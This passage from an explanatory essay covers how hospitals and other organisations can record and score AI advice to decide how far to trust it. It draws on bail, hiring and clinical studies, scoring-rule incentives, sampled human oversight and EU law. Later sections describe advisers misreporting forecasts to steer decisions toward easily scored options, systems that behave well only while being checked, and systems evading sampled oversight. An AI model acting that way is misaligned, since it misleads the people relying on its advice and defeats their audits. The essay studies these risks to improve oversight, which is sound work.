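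The pattern makes sense if the tool learns from past sales. When a part has sold steadily for ten years, the tool has plenty of data, and a merchant's hunch will mostly add noise. With a newer product, the merchant may know why demand is rising before the rise appears in the sales figures. Because the experiment measured profits directly, it didn't have to extrapolate as the bail study did. The main doubt is whether the result applies elsewhere, since another retailer's merchants might know more and a newer tool might handle growing products better.

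### When overriding helped

The bail study contains the best evidence on what separates good overrides from bad ones, because about 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. These judges overrode it no less often than the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Angelova and colleagues looked for an explanation by training a new model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts that the original algorithm used. A judge who does better than this model must be adding something useful that isn't in those facts. The high-skill judges did better, but the low-skill judges did worse, so whatever the low-skill judges added was mostly noise.

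In a survey about setting cash bail, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, while low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records show that low-skill judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges detained more people whom the algorithm rated low-risk, but this didn't detectably reduce misconduct.

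Having information that the system lacks does not guarantee a better decision. The restaurant inspectors knew their neighbourhoods, and the low-skill judges read the same reports as the high-skill ones. Overrides helped when the extra information predicted the outcome, as with the growing products, or when the advice rested on faulty inputs that a person could recognise, as in Allegheny County. They did harm when people replaced a tested prediction with an untested rule of thumb.

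The rate of overrides is a poor way to tell these situations apart. It was a warning sign among the hiring managers, but the best and worst bail judges had similar rates. The reasons people give are more informative, if the ledger recorded them at the time. An analyst could then check whether overrides for "can't afford bail" turned out better than overrides for "lives out of state".

Even then, an organisation may need years of cases to assess one person. Judges who did well in the first half of the bail data tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so some of the difference between judges is lasting skill. But with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to assess any one judge reliably.

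## Using the ledger to decide how far to trust an AI adviser

A hospital with a well-kept ledger still has to decide how to use the AI system. A record that justifies showing the advice to doctors may be far too weak to justify letting the system act alone.

| Decision | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Show the advice to doctors | Silent running in which the advice was accurate for local patients and arrived in time, then a trial that shows it in a random half of cases |
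| Require a reason for overrides | Signs that the advice does better than doctors when they disagree, preferably from a randomised sample |
| Let the system act alone in one class of cases | Results of carrying out the advice in that class, including where doctors would have refused it, and a limit on serious harm |
| Withdraw the system | Results below a level set in advance, or a serious harm whose cause could recur |

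Requiring a reason for refusing advice takes little effort and adds useful information to the ledger, but it also makes refusing more work than accepting. The hospital can reduce this pressure to accept by sometimes asking for a reason when staff agree with the advice too.

The hospital needs less proof to withdraw the system than to extend its role, as long as doctors can still do the work as well as before. A fall in accuracy doesn't justify withdrawal by itself, because the warnings may have prevented the outcomes they predicted. The hospital should also check the cases in which it hid the prediction.

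### Setting thresholds in advance

The hospital should write down its thresholds before it sees any results. If the system makes no difference to patients, a single test at the usual 5% level will still give a false positive 5% of the time. Testing after each tenth of the data arrives, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that to about 19%.

The decision can also depend on the choice of threshold. In the invented hospital's trial, the effect of always following the advice was between −1 and +5 points. Under a cautious rule that the advice must come out ahead even at the low end of that range, the doctors keep the decision. A hospital that is short of doctors might instead let the system act if the trial rules out a loss of more than 2 points, and the system would pass. Either rule is defensible, but choosing between them after seeing the interval amounts to choosing the outcome.

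The hospital should score each type of case separately, as in this invented example:

| Patients | Cases | Change in success rate if the system decides | Change in good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney function | 900 | +4 points | +36 |
| Poor kidney function | 100 | −16 points | −16 |
| All | 1,000 | +2 points | +20 |

On average, the system improves results, but the hospital would do even better by leaving patients with poor kidney function to the doctors. With only 50 of those patients in each arm of a trial, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. That uncertainty is no reason to let the system decide for them, because nothing in the record shows that it would do well. The hospital should also choose in advance which types of case to compare, because if it compares twenty, chance alone will make about one look significantly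 different.

### After a model update

Each score applies to only one version of the model. When the vendor releases a new version, the hospital can run it silently beside the old one on the same patients and study the cases where their advice differs.

A decline in the quality of the advice takes a long time to show up in outcomes. If the success rate after following the advice falls from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs about 140 completed cases for a four in five chance of detecting it. If each outcome takes 12 months to measure, the first of those cases won't be complete until a year after the update. Earlier signs include a jump in how often the system recommends the drug, a change in how often doctors override it, and worse answers on a fixed set of old cases. None of these proves harm, but any of them could justify going back to the old version while the hospital investigates.

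### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose staff followed the advice in n cases and nobody came to serious harm. If the true chance of harm is p in each case, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest harm rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If following the advice would have harmed no one in the n cases recorded in the ledger, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without harm, the bound is 0.3%, a rate that would mean 300 harmed patients if the hospital followed the advice 100,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without harm. A single harm among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

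Even this calculation can understate the risk, because it assumes that staff notice every harm. If they notice only half, the bound doubles. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, which can stop being true as soon as the model is updated.

The bound also covers only the kind of case in which people followed the advice. If doctors caught the dangerous recommendations and overrode them, the clean record is partly due to the doctors. It doesn't show what would happen if the system acted alone, because the system would then carry out the recommendations the doctors overrode.

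A good average can hide terrible advice in the few cases that matter most. Suppose the advice is disastrous in one case out of every 2,000. There is a 61% chance that a ledger of 1,000 cases will include no disasters, and if it includes one, the average will hardly change. A hospital can look for such failures by writing test cases or replaying rare cases from its archives. It can also require a person's approval where a mistake would be irreversible, however good the adviser's record is.

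### How scoring changes the adviser

Scoring an AI adviser can change its advice. If the vendor trains a model on the ledger's scores, or releases whichever version scored best, it will favour models that score well for any reason, including bad reasons. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce predictors that influence outcomes to improve their scores.

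Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each available option and a decision-maker then picks one. The market cancels the forecasts for the other options, because nobody will ever see their results. A ledger that scores only the advice people followed likewise leaves out the advice they didn't follow.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager using a decision market to choose between two developers. The market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert says so, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting the forecast for A. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 69%, the manager hires A, and the expert profits from correcting A's forecast.

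The solution is to give every option some chance of being taken and divide each option's score by that chance. If the manager takes an option 5% of the time, its score is multiplied by 20. Analysts use the same weighting to estimate the value of advice from a randomised sample.

Suppose the manager uses the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The expert receives $1,000 times the improvement in score over the market's earlier forecast. On average, the expert gains $20 by correcting the forecast for A if the manager hires A, and loses $24.20 by lying about B if the manager hires B.

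| How the manager hires and pays | Average payment for honesty | Average payment for lying about B |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favourite, ordinary scores | $0 | $20 |
| Hires the favourite 95% of the time, ordinary scores | $1 | $17.79 |
| Hires the favourite 95% of the time, scores divided by the chance of hiring | $20 | −$4.20 |

Occasional random choices barely help by themselves. With the weighting, the correction for A is worth $20 whoever is the favourite, so the expert gains nothing by changing the decision and loses by lying.

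Chen and colleagues prove that the manager must choose partly at random if honesty is to be an expert's single best policy for every option. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire A. A's result will then never be seen, so two experts who disagree only about A would expect the same payment if they gave the same forecast. No scoring rule can therefore make each of them strictly prefer their own honest forecast.

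### The cost of taking options that look worse

If A really has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B 80%, hiring A one time in 20 lowers the average chance of success by half a percentage point. Doing the same in the invented hospital would mean giving 10 of the 200 patients in disagreement cases the treatment that looked worse. If that treatment's success rate is 10 points lower, then on average one of those 10 patients will do badly when they would otherwise have done well.

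The payments also become erratic. When the manager hires A, the less promising developer, an honest expert receives $2,800 if A finishes on time and owes $5,200 if A doesn't. Cutting the chance of that hire from 5% to 0.1% would multiply both amounts by 50. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible payout grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, so a fixed budget restricts how far a decision-maker can reduce the randomness.

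They also concede that a manager who promises to hire the slower developer now and then is "simply not credible". A hospital has the same problem, for a better reason. It can randomise between treatments when doctors are unsure which is better, but it shouldn't give a patient a drug that everyone expects to do harm in order to keep an adviser honest. It therefore can't use this safeguard for such drugs.

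Some methods avoid the random choices, but each has a drawback. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision-maker who wants the best average result can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay according to the outcome. The expert then does best by recommending the best option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds a small bonus for an accurate forecast of the chosen option. If the best treatment beats the others by at least 5 points, a bonus worth less than 5 points can't make it profitable to recommend a worse one.

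Paying by results requires someone to put a value on every outcome, such as how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. Hudson points out that this is often hard, and that some outcomes could change what the decision-maker values or whether they can report the results honestly.

Scoring an adviser only on accuracy avoids the need to value outcomes, but it rewards the adviser for steering decisions toward options whose results are easier to predict. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If it is honest and the decision-maker takes the better option, its score averages −0.69. By falsely rating the better option at 20%, it can get the decision-maker to take the worse one, and its average improves to −0.56, because an option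 that fails 75% of the time is easier to predict than one that fails half the time.

Hudson's solution uses two advisers and gives each its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the decision towards a predictable option would then raise both accuracy scores equally, so neither adviser would gain. The proof assumes both advisers know the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method only in a toy environment.

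The problem mostly disappears when the outcome is visible whatever people decide, as with share prices or tumour mutations. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score for valuing recommendations in this situation, whether or not anyone follows them. The paper also explains that the score fails when the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen option.

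### How scoring changes people

A ledger also records what the human decision-makers do, and they know it. In the first invented example, 60 of the 200 patients whose doctors disagreed with the system did badly. A manager who reads only those 60 entries will see only overrides that were followed by bad outcomes, and none of the patients whom an override protected.

If bad results lead to an inquiry only when the doctor overrode the advice, the safest course for the doctor is to follow it. Penda's clinical officers had a similar reason to clear red alerts once the company compared their rates. Disagreements, which are the most useful cases for the ledger, then become rarer, and this looks like growing trust in the system.

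The hospital can limit this by reviewing a random sample of followed advice as well as the overrides, and by hiding the outcomes from the reviewers. It should also be cautious about grading individuals, since the bail study had hundreds of cases per judge and even that was generally too few.

Good advice can also make people careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematics. He could check their judgments against the applicants' real test scores, which the recruiters couldn't see. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations whose quality varied at random, and they knew which quality they were getting.

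Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to accept its choice automatically, and improved as they went along. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking a candidate takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad for the recruiter as the effort of checking, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right about each candidate, the recruiter checks them all and makes no mistakes. At 93%, the recruiter stops checking and gets 7% wrong. Real checking is less reliable, and a good enough AI would eventually outperform a recruiter working with a weaker one, so this is a poor argument for buying worse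 software. But it does mean a hospital can't assume its doctors will keep catching errors as often as they did when the system was new.

The ledger can help detect this if it records how long people spend on each case and whether they open the patient's chart before accepting the advice. The hospital could also give doctors occasional practice cases with advice it knows is wrong.

### Relying on the record of a highly capable AI

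Keeping such records becomes more important as AI systems become more persuasive, because a fluent adviser can win trust by sounding right, and a dated record shows how often its advice was actually right. Incompetence in common decisions will show up within a few hundred cases, and people have no grounds to trust a system with larger decisions if it does badly in those.

An AI adviser's good record on common decisions is much weaker evidence of how well it will advise on rare ones. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trusted AI advisers could help governments and the public recognise catastrophic risks and agree on a response. But Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including that it is hard to check whether such advice is wise. A government decides only once whether to sign a particular treaty, and the consequences may take decades to appear, by which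 time the system that gave the advice will no longer be in use.

A ledger also compares the advice only with the decision, so both can be worse than an option that nobody mentioned. Leaving out a detail about the outcomes can be just as damaging. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software:

| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
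|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

With all four outcomes listed, the old software is slightly better, at 7.6 to 7.45. But if the adviser reports only a single chance of "failure", and the company assumes that half of failures are minor, the new software appears better, at 7.8 to 7.1. Every probability in the advice was accurate, so scoring the forecasts in a ledger would not reveal the problem.

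Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to reveal the simplest set of outcomes that includes everything relevant to the decision. Two advisers can reveal it if one proposes a list of outcomes and the other gets a reward for splitting an entry in a way that changes the decision, such as separating major failures from minor ones. The main result assumes both advisers have the same information, so it offers little protection against something neither knows.

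The most useful advice may also be to reconsider the question. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, an April 2026 research note that presents its conclusions as very tentative, gives the hypothetical example of the head of an AI company asking for help. The safety team can't rule out that the latest model is deceptive and wants to pause development, but competitors are rumoured to be close behind.

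In Forethought's ideal response, the AI suggests alternatives to simply pausing or continuing, such as a 90-day pause with set criteria for resuming, and points out that the rumours may be wrong. It also asks what evidence would make the company stop, and whether one person should be making the decision at all. When Forethought put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely challenged how the decision was being made.

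A ledger has no good way to score the ideal response. The advice field contains no recommendation for the executive to accept or reject, and if the company brings in its board, nobody can say what the original decision would have produced. Experts could grade the response, but in the clinic studies, expert grades improved far more clearly than patients' outcomes did. A vendor that trained its models to do well in ledgers might also teach them to give firm answers to badly framed questions, because a ledger can score firm answers.

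The hardest problem is a system that behaves differently when it expects people to check its work. Every estimate from a ledger depends on past cases being representative of future ones. If a system gives good advice while people are deciding whether to trust it, and worse advice once they do, even a million past cases of good advice would be misleading. Keeping the choice of audited cases secret helps with routine decisions, but it helps less with a decision so important that the system could recognise it from the question.

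### Consulting a human in a small share of cases

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a form of oversight that would work for systems that act too fast for an ordinary ledger. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a human before each action. Whether or not it consults the human, the system predicts what they would say and uses that prediction in its decision. When the human is consulted, their answer can arrive long afterwards and shows whether the prediction was right.

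Here the system is scored only on the cases a human examines, unlike the counterfactual oracle, which was scored only when nobody read its answer. The system must not be able to tell in advance which cases will be examined, or it could predict carefully in those and carelessly elsewhere.

One person could oversee many machines this way and spend hours on a decision that a machine had to make in a second. Arbital also suggests testing whether the system is ready by recording the circumstances of some decisions, then checking whether the AI or a human acting quickly better predicts what people conclude after long thought.

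At such a low rate, the rare-harm bound becomes a serious limitation. A human would examine about 100 of 10 million decisions, and even if they approved of all 100, the true disapproval rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300,000 decisions. A strong predictor might need few consultations to learn what people want, but checking that it has learned takes many more. The hospital could consult people more often where a mistake would be serious.

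The proposal also differs from a shadow ledger because it measures whether the system acted as a thoughtful person would have wanted. This is a kind of process grading, and that person may be wrong about what will happen. Like other forms of oversight, the proposal depends on the system cooperating. Arbital acknowledges that a flexible system that wanted to exclude people would have many opportunities to do so.

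### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require parts of a ledger for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. If they have reason to think that the system poses a risk, as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

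These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The earlier date covers credit assessment and hiring, and the later one covers medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

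Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template. The technical standards are late too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that people oversee an AI system. It recommends recording who reviews the system's output, what authority they have, what should make them intervene and whom they should then contact. Those records would help someone keeping a ledger, but an organisation could have all of them and still not know whether its reviewers' interventions did any good.

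In the United States, the duties vary by sector and state. In April 2025, a White House budget office memorandum required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight, and gave them a year to comply. Neither that memorandum nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to estimate what would have happened if people had followed the advice they rejected.
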